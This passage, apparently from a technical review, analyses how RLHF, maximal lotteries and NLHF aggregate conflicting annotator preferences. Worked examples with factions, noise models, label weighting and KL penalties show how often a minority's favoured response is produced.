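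Even knowing how much each person values each response may not settle which response is better. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal and a vote between the two would tie, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Nash welfare reflects this preference by multiplying people's values instead of adding them. With two people, one from each half, the first response scores 2 × 2 = 4 and the second scores 3 × 1 = 3.

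The case for the compromise is stronger when the same people would otherwise keep losing. If the same two factions disagree on every prompt, with rankings like those in the example, the maximal lottery always gives B its last choice, while the Borda score gives everyone their second choice. If the splits are unrelated from prompt to prompt, the maximal lottery gives a typical annotator their first choice about 60% of the time. Many people would prefer that to always getting their second choice, especially if the second choices are bland.

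Maximal lotteries would still produce some bland answers, because they also pick a shared second choice when there are three factions and none is a majority. But they prevent a compromise from winning when a majority agrees on a different favourite.

### When the minority's favourite wins

The same averaging can also select a minority's favourite. In an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three people rank the colours blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Each colour gets a point whenever a person ranks it above another colour. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although a majority rank blue first.

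The condition for m to outscore a applies here too, with blue as a, red as m and green as d. The only difference is that red is now the minority's first choice. If all colours are equally common in the comparisons, red wins whenever the minority has more than a third of the votes. Red's win also depends on the majority ranking it above green, which gives red 3 of its 7 points. If the majority ranked the colours blue, green, red, blue would have 6 points, green 5 and red 4.

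This makes strategic voting possible. Suppose the two people who favour red actually prefer blue to green. If they vote honestly, blue wins with 8 points to red's 7 and green's 0. If they pretend to prefer green to blue, blue drops to 6 and red wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators in RLHF have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. Under a maximal lottery, the two couldn't gain from this, because a majority ranks blue first. Under Borda, the majority can also defend itself by pretending to prefer green to red. If both sides misreport, blue still wins, but green finishes only one point behind.

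In the earlier 45/35/20 cycle, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, the Borda score also favours a minority, although there is no majority to overrule. The scores are 0.65 + 0.45 = 1.10 for a, 0.35 + 0.80 = 1.15 for b, and 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75 for c. RLHF would always answer b, while the maximal lottery picks b with a probability of only 0.10. Response b has the highest Borda score because only 20% of annotators rank it last, compared with 35% for a and 45% for c.

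Which rule is better for a minority then depends on the minority:

| Faction | Share | Rank of b, the Borda winner | Lottery gives first choice | Lottery gives second choice | Lottery gives last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | Second | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| B | 35% | First | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| C | 20% | Third | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Faction B does far better under the Borda score than under the lottery. Faction C, the smallest, always gets its last choice under the Borda score but gets it only a tenth of the time under the lottery.

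The lottery does poorly by Borda's standard. Its expected score is 0.60 × 1.10 + 0.10 × 1.15 + 0.30 × 0.75 = 1.00 points, the same as for a response picked uniformly at random. The lottery ties on average with every response in its support, so if the support is the whole list, its expected Borda score must be exactly half the maximum. Unlike a uniform choice, the lottery doesn't lose to a model that always answers a, but people who judge rules by average rank will see its low score as a waste.

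### Training a small model on both targets

The five people have the same preferences as the invented population in Maura-Rivero and colleagues' experiment on Gemma 2 2b, described earlier. The researchers used three copies of the model without instruction tuning. One became the reward model. They trained the second with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, to score highly on that reward, and the third with self-play preference optimisation (SPO), Swamy and colleagues' method. They also ran both methods on an equal-thirds cycle.

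| Invented population | Trained with PPO | Trained with SPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% blue, red, green; 40% red, green, blue | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| The same people without green | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| Equal-thirds cycle | Always green | About a third each |

The PPO results in the first two rows match the Borda calculation. In the cycle, all three colours have the same Borda score, so chance variation in the sampled comparisons probably decided which colour got the highest reward. Training then amplified that tiny lead until the policy chose that colour with certainty. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the winning colour arbitrary, and another run could have produced red or blue.

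The two methods differ in where the comparison responses come from. SPO samples several answers from the current model and rewards each one by the average fraction of people who prefer it to the others in the batch. As the model stops producing "green", green also disappears from the comparisons, so D(d) in the inequality above shrinks toward zero and blue overtakes red. With a fixed reward model, green continues to affect the scores even if the trained model never produces it. The researchers made 10% of each SPO batch a uniform sample of the three colours, but green would then supply only about 3% of the comparisons, far too few to keep red ahead of blue.

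The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the target, because the SPO run used 30 epochs and batches of 128, while the PPO run used 4 epochs, batches of 16 and a higher learning rate. The results agree with the theory, so these settings are unlikely to explain them. In *EGGROLL-IPO*, Lamerton, Sarkar and colleagues kept the optimiser the same and changed only the objective. The optimiser, EGGROLL, tries out variations of a model and needs just one score from each machine. They report that counting preferences as plus or minus one recovers Borda scoring, and that an objective aimed at the maximal lottery did better in tests with cycles and irrelevant alternatives.

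These controlled tests show that the choice of target matters for certain patterns of preferences, but not how often real annotators produce a compromise like m or a minority winner like red.

### Average welfare

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove the maximal lottery's advantage over the Borda score on average welfare, mentioned earlier. In their model, a user who values x at u(x) and y at u(y), on a scale from 0 to 1, prefers x to y with probability σ(η·(u(x) − u(y))). The parameter η measures how closely votes follow values. When η is near zero, votes are close to coin tosses, and when it is very large, users almost always choose the response they value more. The paper defines a rule's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value the rule achieves.

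With unlimited votes and no penalty for leaving the reference policy, the maximal lottery's distortion is

(η/2)·(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. If each user supplies only one comparison, no rule can guarantee less. The Borda score has a higher distortion for every η. For large η it is at least about η, and it is never more than the square of the lottery's. Gölz and colleagues illustrate the scale by supposing that users choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1% of the time, which makes η about 4.60. The lottery's distortion is then about 2.34, and the Borda score's is somewhere between that and 5.50.

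The proof for the lottery replaces the curve σ with a straight-line bound. If U(x) is the average value of x and ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η, the probability that x beats y exceeds 1/2 by at most η·(U(x)/4 − ℓ·U(y)). The lottery doesn't lose on average to any response, including the best one. The bound must therefore be at least zero when x is drawn from the lottery and y is the best response, so the best response's value is at most 1/(4ℓ) times the lottery's. When η is 4.60, ℓ is about 0.107 and this factor is 2.34. The Borda score compares its winner with the best response only indirectly, through the average comparison response, so its proof has to apply the bound twice, which squares the factor.

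The hardest case for every rule involves a small group with strong preferences. Suppose 2.3% of users value b at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 97.7% value b at 0 and every other response at 0.01. With η at 4.60, the few strong preferences for b balance the many weak ones against it, and every pairwise contest ends in a tie. Response b has 2.34 times the average value of any other, but this difference does not appear in the votes. If the group is slightly smaller, b narrowly loses every contest and the maximal lottery gives it zero probability.

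RLHF can do much worse if training has to stay close to the reference policy. The lottery's bound doesn't change when both players in the game face the same limit on distance from that policy, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η. In a version of Gölz and colleagues' example, 96% of users value a at 1, m at about 0.22 and b at 0. The other 4% value b at 1 and both a and m at 0. Suppose η is 4.60 and at least 99% of comparison responses are a, so the scores of m and b depend almost entirely on how often they beat a. Response b beats a 4.9% of the time and m beats it 4.6% of the time, so b gets the higher reward, although m beats b by 70 to 30. If the reference policy almost never produces a, and training can't change that, RLHF moves the model to b. The average value is then about 0.04, compared with 0.21 for m.

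### Why the averages don't settle the minority question

A rule can achieve the highest possible average utility and still give a minority nothing. If 60% of users value only a and 40% value only b, always answering a gives an average utility of 0.6, which no policy can exceed. Its distortion on this population is 1, the best possible, but the 40% who value b get zero utility. Gölz and colleagues say that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient, and they leave fairness for later work.

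The guarantee also depends on noise in the votes. In the four-response example, annotators always vote according to their rankings, which corresponds to an infinite η, and both rules' distortions are then unbounded. Some noise would help the compromise, because people choose more randomly between responses they value almost equally. Suppose η is 4.60, and everyone values their favourite at 1, their last choice at 0 and m at some v in between. Once v passes about 0.69, enough members of A choose m by chance for it to beat a, and the maximal lottery picks m as well. m already has the higher average value once v passes 0.6.

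Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that the lottery's guarantee for the whole population doesn't extend to groups within it. They tested this using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Each person in the training data supplied one simulated comparison based on their ratings, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure how well a policy served each group. The six overlapping groups included everyone together and groups based on age, coffee expertise and having children. A group's distortion was the average value its members would get from the best single lottery for that group, divided by the average value they got from the policy.

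The distortion of the worst-served group averaged 1.28 under NLHF, compared with 1.12 for serving the four coffees at random. NLHF raised welfare for the population as a whole but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-served group would have been better off with no training. A method that served different lotteries to different groups reduced the worst-served group's distortion to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly because their tastes differed from the average, so these numbers are weak evidence of how a typical group would fare. They also kept every policy fairly close to the uniform mixture, and the exact maximal lottery could leave the worst-served group worse off.

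Training helped the worst-served group in the second study, which used six answers explaining why the sky is blue. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers while playing sixteen personas who differed in age, education and taste in writing. The worst group's distortion was 1.36 under NLHF and 1.74 under the random policy. Two of the six answers were factually wrong, and the random policy gave them a third of the probability. When some answers are bad for nearly everyone, a single policy for the whole population can help every group, even if it ignores their remaining differences. Neither study trained a model on Borda scores, so it is unknown whether RLHF would have served the worst group better than NLHF did.

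## From annotators' labels to margins

Developers have to estimate the margin for each pair of responses from labels that record which of the two an annotator picked. The estimate depends on how firmly annotators hold their preferences, how much weight each annotator's labels get, and how many labels there are. A change in any of these can move the probability of a minority's favourite response from 0 to 1, even if nobody changes their mind.

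### Intensity enters through noise

With two factions, the larger one takes everything if annotators always vote according to their rankings. In the Bradley–Terry noise model of Gölz and colleagues, they only tend to, and η sets how closely votes follow utilities. Someone who values y at u(y) and y′ at u(y′) then has an expected margin of tanh(η·(u(y) − u(y′))/2), where tanh rises almost in a straight line near zero and levels off at 1. The population's margin adds these terms up over the factions:

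M(y,y′) = sum of share × tanh(η × utility gap / 2).

Take the 60/40 factions with a compromise m. Everyone values their own favourite at 1, m at 0.7 and the other faction's favourite at 0. Faction A prefers a to m by a gap of 0.3, and faction B prefers m to a by a gap of 0.7, so

M(m,a) = 0.4·tanh(0.35η) − 0.6·tanh(0.15η).

| η | Members of A who pick a over m | Members of B who pick m over a | All labels for m over a | Lottery |
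|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65% | 80% | 53% | m |
| 4 | 77% | 94% | 52% | m |
| 6 | 86% | 99% | 48% | a |
| No noise | 100% | 100% | 40% | a |

Response m gets all the probability when η is below about 4.9, and response a gets all of it when η is above that. Response b gets none because it loses to both at every η.

When η is close to zero, each margin is about η/2 times the difference in average utility, so the lottery picks the response with the highest average. Here that is m, whose average is 0.70, compared with 0.60 for a and 0.40 for b. But the margins are then tiny. At an η of 0.1, m leads a by only 0.005, and it would take roughly 160,000 labels to be reasonably confident of that lead.

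Noise can also let a minority's favourite win. Suppose a and b are the only responses, the 60% prefer a by a gap of 0.2, the 40% prefer b by a gap of 1, and η is 2. Then M(b,a) = 0.4·tanh(1) − 0.6·tanh(0.2), or about 0.19, so b gets probability 1. In the earlier college-advice chatbot example, the answer that mentions the grant could win this way if the richer students barely mind it and the poorer ones badly need it.

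A minority's stronger preference helps it only up to a point, because a minority whose members pick b every time still contributes no more than its share. If the majority has share α and each of its members picks a with probability q, then b can win only if α·q is below 1/2. This requires q to be below 83% for a 60% majority and below 56% for a 90% majority, so a 90% majority can have only a slight preference for a.

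This all assumes that noisy answers indicate indifference. Brodkey and colleagues, like Gölz and colleagues, give everyone the same η, but people who are rushing or reading in a second language may answer erratically about things that matter to them. Suppose both factions have a utility gap of 1, but A's members answer with an η of 1 and B's with an η of 4. Then b wins by about 0.11 because B's members labelled more carefully. Conversely, someone with a slight but settled preference who picks the same response every time will seem to care strongly.

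Developers can't distinguish these cases using pooled labels. In the two-response example, b gets about 59% of the labels, as it would in a population with 59% firm supporters of b. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), identifying the hidden types of annotator in a mixed population requires rankings of three or more responses rather than pairwise labels. Asking each person about each pair many times would also help. Gölz and colleagues point out that the noisy answers would reveal that person's utilities, up to a constant. Developers rarely have such data, and they can't sort people into clusters from a single label per person.

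### Counting people, labels or groups

A margin is a fraction of annotators by definition, but a fraction of labels is easier to compute. Suppose A has 60 annotators and B has 40, all voting by their rankings, and each member of B labels twice as many comparisons as each member of A:

| What counts equally | Weight of A | Weight of B | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each annotator | 60% | 40% | a |
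| Each label | 43% | 57% | b |
| Each faction | 50% | 50% | Any mixture of a and b |

Annotators' workloads vary. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a preference dataset, Community Alignment, in which the median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in an older dataset, PRISM. If conversations in both datasets yield similar numbers of labels, a developer who merged the datasets and counted labels would give a typical Community Alignment annotator about four times the weight of a typical PRISM annotator.

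With two united factions, reweighting only moves the point at which the whole outcome flips. If each of B's labels counts k times in a 60/40 population, b has probability 0 until k reaches 1.5 and probability 1 after that. No choice of k makes the model answer b 40% of the time. In the 45/35/20 cycle, weights have a more gradual effect. If C's members label twice as much as everyone else and the developer counts labels, the probabilities of a, b and c change from 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 to about 0.33, 0.25 and 0.42, so b gains more than c even though faction C supplied the extra labels.

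Counting labels can also give the groups different weights on different pairs of responses. Suppose A ranks the responses a, m, b and B ranks them b, m, a. If A supplies 60 of the 100 labels comparing a with b, a wins by 0.2. If B supplies 60 of the 100 labels on each of the other two pairs, m beats a and b beats m, also by 0.2. The pooled margins form a cycle, and the lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Two united factions with fixed weights could not produce this cycle, which arises only because each group's share of the labels differs between pairs.

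Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, avoid this by recording which group each label came from. For each pair of responses, they compute a margin within each group: wins minus losses, divided by the number of labels. They then average the groups' margins with equal weights and look for the von Neumann winner of the averaged matrix. A group that labels twice as much gets a more precise margin but no more influence. A group with no labels on a pair counts as evenly split on it, so groups still lose influence where their data is missing.

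Zhong and colleagues prove that with exactly two groups, equal weights and Bradley–Terry noise, the von Neumann winner is the response with the highest total utility, whatever the value of η. Suppose the utility gap between two responses is x for the first group and y for the second, where a gap is negative if that group prefers the other response. The averaged margin is positive when tanh(ηx/2) exceeds tanh(−ηy/2), which happens exactly when x + y is positive. So m, with a total utility of 1.4 against 1 for a and 1 for b, wins at every η, and the switch at 4.9 disappears.

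The result fails with three groups. If two of them prefer a by 0.4 and the third prefers b by 1, b has the higher total utility, but a wins when η is 4. Even with two groups, the rule cannot choose between responses whose total utilities tie. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which each half of the population values its favourite at 1, the compromise at 0.5 and the other half's favourite at 0. Every pair ties, so the lottery may return any of the three. They prefer to learn each group's utilities separately and maximise their product, which selects the compromise.

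Zhong and colleagues simulated two groups with three responses, where one group supplied twice as many comparisons as the other. As the data grew, their method approached the best possible worst-case margin, while pooling by labels left a persistent gap. This is expected because they measured the gap in the game with equal group weights, and pooling by labels solves a different game. The simulation shows that the two targets differ, but it can't show that equal weights are right. Zhong and colleagues call this weighting a normative choice.

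Somebody also has to decide what counts as a group. At equal weights, A and B tie. If a developer recognises two subgroups within A, the weights become two thirds and one third, and a wins outright. The weights don't always matter, though. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* lists a property called population consistency, which means a lottery that is maximal for each group separately is maximal for every mixture of them. Where the groups' lotteries differ, the paper proposes choosing the lottery with the best worst case over a range of weights.

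### Who is in the pool

Recruitment determines each group's weight, which is its share of the annotators. A faction that makes up 40% of users but 10% of annotators has a weight of 10%. Even if its members feel strongly, its favourite can win only if the other 90% are nearly indifferent.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites earlier findings that the Global South is under-represented, and that models mispredict the preferences of minority annotators even when they predict the majority's well. These mispredictions can persist after a developer corrects the weights, because a reweighted margin is only as accurate as the predictions used to compute it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends borrowing three practices from survey research: defining the target population, recruiting to quotas, and using several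 channels to reach under-represented groups.

Newer datasets cover more languages and countries. Community Alignment includes Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, and OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries for its CoVal dataset. CoVal's participants ranked several responses to each prompt, and such rankings could help identify hidden types.

There is also evidence that groups differ less than one might fear. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) collected about 23,000 judgments of everyday scenarios, with ten people judging each scenario. The rate at which people chose actions that expressed a given trait was similar across all the demographic groups in the pool. Most participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, though, and this rate is an average over scenarios. Two groups with the same average could still choose opposite actions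 in particular scenarios, and a lottery for one prompt depends on preferences in that particular case. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey in which over 1,000 people largely agreed with the company's written rules for its models, but general agreement with a document is weak evidence of the margin between two specific answers.

Demographic groups aren't necessarily factions. If half of every age group prefers a and the other half prefers b, comparing age groups shows no difference, even though the population is evenly divided.

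### Majority-vote labels

Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments take a majority vote on each pair and train on the winner, treating the dissenting labels as noise. Under standard reward fitting, the majority vote replaces the Borda order with the Copeland order, which ranks responses by how many pairwise contests they win. Under a maximal lottery, it turns every margin into 1 or −1, which gives Kreweras's version of the rule.

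Majority labels make no difference when there is a Condorcet winner, since it wins either way. In the 45/35/20 cycle, they remove the information that b beats c by a lot and c beats a by a little. All three margins become equal, and so do the probabilities. In practice, the majority usually comes from a small panel, whose verdict varies with who is on it. If many independent panels judge each pair and the developer pools their verdicts, the effect depends on the size of the panels:

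| Labels that enter the margins | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotator's own label | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Majority of 3 annotators | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Majority of 25 annotators | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Majority of everyone | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Panels of three change little. Larger panels help b, the favourite of 35%, and hurt a, the favourite of 45%. The probabilities would still be a third each with factions of 49%, 49% and 2%, so the equal split isn't a form of proportionality.

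In the two-response example with noise, b wins because the 60% often pick it by chance. If a developer asked each annotator the same question enough times and kept only that person's majority answer, the noise would disappear and a would win.

Majority labels also hide disagreement from anyone who looks at the data later. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* describes a finding that models trained on aggregated labels get the same reward for a decisive choice whether annotators agreed strongly or barely. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) fitted models to the safety judgments of different demographic groups. For most groups, it found rules that pick out content the majority labelled safe but the group considered unsafe. These judgments rate single items, so they don't give margins between responses, but a majority vote would erase the disagreement in the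 same way. The paper suggests adding the rules of under-represented groups to the majority's. Such rules can only make a verdict stricter, so this wouldn't help a minority that finds the model too cautious.

### Too few labels

Suppose the true split is 52/48 in favor of a, and a developer collects 100 independent comparisons of a and b. Response b leads in about 31% of such samples and ties in another 7%. The lottery gives probability 1 to whichever response leads, so b gets probability 1 when it leads and 0 when a does. With 1,000 comparisons, b still leads about 10% of the time.

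If a developer collects labels for each prompt separately, these errors produce a kind of accidental representation. Take many prompts, each with a 60/40 split, and draw new annotators for each one:

| Annotators per prompt | Prompts on which b gets all the probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 9 | 27% |
| 25 | 15% |
| 101 | 2% |

With one annotator per prompt, the lottery returns that person's favourite, which is random dictatorship. Adding annotators makes the estimate of the majority more accurate and the minority's favourite rarer. A developer who adds them may think the model has become less fair to the 40%, when it has only come closer to its target. The minority's representation is also odd, because everyone who sends a given prompt gets the same answer.

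These numbers hold only if the labels are independent. With a 60/40 split, 100 comparisons by 100 different people put b ahead less than 2% of the time. If ten people each label ten very similar prompts and always answer the same way, the sample contains only ten independent opinions, and b leads about 17% of the time. Community Alignment, which its creators describe as the first preference dataset with several annotators per prompt, has 2,582 prompts labelled by at least ten people. This improves on one label per prompt, but a group of ten includes nobody from a 20% faction about 11% of the time.

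Small groups and rare responses need the most data. In Brodkey and colleagues' method, the number of users needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to the group's size, so a 5% group requires ten times as many users overall as a 50% group. They reduce the data needed by pairing a response drawn from the current policy with a random alternative, which lowers the relevant factor in their bound from 45 to 9 when there are ten responses. In Gölz and colleagues' error bound for NLHF, the main term is about ten times as large when the rarest response makes up 1% of the comparison responses as when it makes up 10%.

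A minority's favourite may well be that rare response. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that language models produce similar responses by default, so annotators never see some of the options that many of them would prefer. Community Alignment therefore used a sampling method designed to make the candidate responses differ.

Some methods build the uncertainty into the game, which can give a minority's favourite some probability. Zhong and colleagues subtract a penalty from every margin between two different responses, set by the group with the fewest labels for that pair. For two groups, two responses, one prompt and 95% confidence, the penalty is about 3.6/√n, where n is that group's number of labels. Suppose the averaged margin of a over b is 0.2 and n is 100. The penalty is then 0.36, and the penalised game gives b a probability of about 22%. This probability is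 a hedge against having misidentified the winner, not a measure of how many people favour b. Once n passes about 320, the penalty falls below 0.2 and b gets zero.

### Merging prompts

In theory each prompt has its own margins and its own lottery, so a group that loses on one prompt can win on another. In practice, as Halpern and colleagues stress, the labels cover only a sparse set of comparisons, and a preference model must generalise from them to new prompts and new people. If the model can't distinguish two kinds of prompt, it treats their separate electorates as one.

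Suppose three quarters of prompts are general questions and one quarter are medical, and each has a short and a detailed answer. Of the annotators, 40% always prefer the short answer, 30% always prefer the detailed one, and the other 30% prefer short answers to general questions and detailed answers to medical ones. The short answer wins by 70 to 30 on general questions, and the detailed one wins by 60 to 40 on medical questions. With a separate lottery for each kind of question, the annotators who always want detail get it on a quarter of prompts. With a single lottery for all prompts, short answers win by 62.5 to 37.5, and the model never gives a detailed answer. The annotators who want detail only on medical questions then don't get it, even though they are in the majority on both kinds of question.

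Keeping prompts separate reduces accuracy. With 10,000 labels in total, a developer who distinguishes 100 kinds of prompt has about 100 labels for each kind, and far fewer for each pair of responses.

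## How training near a reference model changes a minority's probability

With a 60/40 split, the maximal lottery never returns b, but a model trained with NLHF may still return it fairly often. Halpern and colleagues note that deployed NLHF penalises the model for moving away from the reference policy, the model as it was before preference training. With this penalty, every response the reference policy can produce keeps some probability. That probability depends on the strength of the penalty, how likely the reference policy was to produce the response, and the annotators' preferences.

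### The equilibrium with a penalty

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π, π_ref) = sum over y of π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The divergence between the trained policy π and the reference policy π_ref is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. Munos and colleagues define a game in which each player tries to win comparisons but receives a penalty of τ times its own divergence from the reference. They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium for any τ above zero.

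To find it, hold the opponent's policy fixed and write P(y ≻ π) for the probability that response y wins against a response drawn from that policy. At the best reply, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so the quantity

P(y ≻ π) − τ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − τ

must be the same for every response. At equilibrium both players use the same policy, and rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ).

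The exponential is never zero, so any response that the reference policy can produce keeps some probability after training. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, training leaves it at zero, however many annotators want it. Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, training can change the odds between two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ).

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this policy as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better moves more often but still sometimes choose worse ones.

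### The 60/40 split with a penalty

If 60% of annotators prefer a to b, then a's win rate against the model is always 0.1 higher than b's, whatever mixture the model uses. The odds of a to b are therefore the reference odds times exp(0.1/τ). The probability of b is:

| Penalty τ | Reference gives b 50% | Reference gives b 5% | Reference gives b 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.247 | 40% | 3.4% | 73% |
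| 0.1 | 27% | 1.9% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 0.7% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

With equal reference odds, a τ of about 0.247 happens to give b a 40% probability, which matches the share of annotators who prefer it. With a τ of 0.01, b appears about once in 22,000 answers, too rarely for most users to notice.

The reference policy can matter more than the vote. At a τ of 0.1, b's probability ranges from about 2% to 60% across the reference policies in the table, although the annotators are the same. If the reference policy gives b a probability above 73%, the trained model still gives b more often than a, even though most annotators prefer a. A minority's preferred response may therefore keep a high probability if its view was common in the pretraining data, but it gets almost no probability if that view was rare.

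The penalty also removes the jump in b's probability as its support crosses one half. If 501 of 1,000 annotators prefer a, the unpenalised lottery gives b zero probability. With a τ of 0.1 and equal reference odds, b gets 49.8%, and two annotators switching to b would raise that only to 50.2%. At an exact tie, the model keeps its reference odds, so the penalty selects one of the many maximal lotteries.

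But errors in the estimated margin now change b's probability, even when the estimate correctly identifies which side is ahead. Suppose a preference model overstates the majority and predicts that 80% prefer a. Without a penalty, this error changes nothing, because a wins anyway. With a τ of 0.1 and equal reference odds, it reduces b's probability from 27% to 5%.

### Cycles and compromises

In a cycle, the penalty can raise one minority's probability while lowering another's. Take the 45/35/20 factions, where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and suppose the reference policy gives each response one third:

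| Penalty τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

At a τ of 0.1, b's probability is three times what it is in the maximal lottery, while the probability of c, the smallest faction's favourite, is about a third lower. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, so a response's win rate against the policy is close to its win rate against the reference. The win rate against the reference is the response's Borda score, with comparison responses drawn from the reference policy. Strongly penalised NLHF therefore behaves somewhat like Borda averaging, and b has the highest Borda score in this cycle.

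The same effect can make the compromise response the most likely answer. In the earlier example with responses a, m, d and b, the maximal lottery picks a and the Borda score picks the compromise, m. With a uniform reference policy, the model's most likely answer is m when τ is above about 0.34 and a when τ is lower. At 0.34, though, the model is still quite close to uniform, with a and m at about 32% each.

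Liu and colleagues' condition for mixed answers, that there is no Condorcet winner, assumes that the KL penalty shrinks to zero. At any fixed penalty, NLHF and RLHF both give mixed answers on every prompt.

### Matching the vote with RLHF

RLHF normally includes a KL penalty too. If β is its strength and r(y) is the fitted reward, the best policy is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

This has the same form as the NLHF equilibrium, except that the reward stays fixed while a win rate changes with the policy. With two responses, the fitted reward gap is the logarithm of the vote odds, so a 60/40 split gives a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 1 and the reference odds are equal, the model answers a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time. The same β works for every split, which is not true of any τ in NLHF:

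| Annotators who prefer b | b under RLHF, β = 1 | b under NLHF, τ = 0.25 | b under NLHF, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 27% |
| 30% | 30% | 31% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 23% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 17% | 2% |
| 0% | 0% | 12% | 0.7% |

When there are only two responses, their NLHF payoffs differ by at most 0.5, even if the vote is unanimous. A penalty that gives a 40% minority's response a probability of 40% therefore also gives 12% to a response that nobody prefers. The gap between RLHF rewards has no such limit. With two responses and a penalty weight β of 1, RLHF is therefore the more proportional method, despite its reputation for ignoring minorities. With a β of 0.1, RLHF would give the minority's response less than 2% when the vote is 60/40.

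*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls a policy "preference matching" if each response's probability is proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is the response's reward. The opposite extreme, preference collapse, can happen even with a KL penalty if the reference policy almost never gives the minority's response.

They found that reference policies are often very lopsided. When they sampled two responses to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B, one was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is partly responsible, because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities and shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

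This may exaggerate the problem for minorities. If annotators care only about which answer a text gives, all texts with the same answer have the same reward, so training multiplies the reference probability of each text, and therefore the answer's total, by the same factor. Two texts can have very unequal probabilities even if the answers they give are about equally common overall.

To remove the influence of the reference policy, Xiao and colleagues looked for a different penalty. Suppose training maximises the average of r(y) + R(π(y)) for some function R. At the best policy, r + R(π) + π·R′(π) must be the same for every response. A matching policy has r = log π plus a constant, so R must satisfy

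R(π) + π·R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π·R(π). Integrating gives R(π) = −log π, plus terms that don't affect the best policy. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out the policy is. The right penalty is therefore an entropy bonus with a weight of 1 and no reference policy.

OPT-1.3B, a small model, produced gibberish when trained this way. Its perplexity, which is low for fluent text, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Most possible strings of words are meaningless, and the entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading probability over them. The fix was to apply the bonus only to responses that the reference policy finds reasonably likely and keep the KL penalty for the rest. This brings back some dependence on the reference policy, which determines which responses get the bonus.

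### What matching does not give a minority

A matching policy reproduces the reward model's preferences, which may differ from the annotators' first choices. The rewards fitted earlier give probabilities of about 31% to response a, 39% to m, 13% to d and 17% to b. Response b is the favourite of 40% of annotators, but its probability is less than half that of m, which nobody ranks first. Response d still gets 13%, although everyone prefers m to it.

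Matching also depends on how many wordings each answer has. If a and b split 60/40 and we add an exact copy of a, both copies get the same reward, and b's probability falls from 40% to 25%. A KL penalty avoids this if the two copies divide the reference probability that a had alone.

Changing the payoff in the NLHF game doesn't solve the matching problem either. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vote share P(y ≻ y′) with a function of it, Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)). The game still selects the Condorcet winner if Ψ is at least Ψ(1/2) when y has a majority and below Ψ(1/2) when it doesn't. Any such payoff gives b zero probability at 60/40, so it can't match the vote. Payoffs without this property don't solve the problem either, because the paper proves that no smooth function of the vote shares guarantees a single equilibrium that matches a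 target policy, even if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

This game has no KL penalty, and adding one changes the result. Suppose the payoff is the logarithm of the vote odds and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The payoff is then r(y) − r(y′), so each player's best policy doesn't depend on what the other does. With a KL penalty of strength 1 and a uniform reference policy, both players choose each response y with probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which is preference matching. The game is then equivalent to RLHF, so it has the same difficulty with real reference policies, which are never uniform over text.

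### Stopping before the equilibrium

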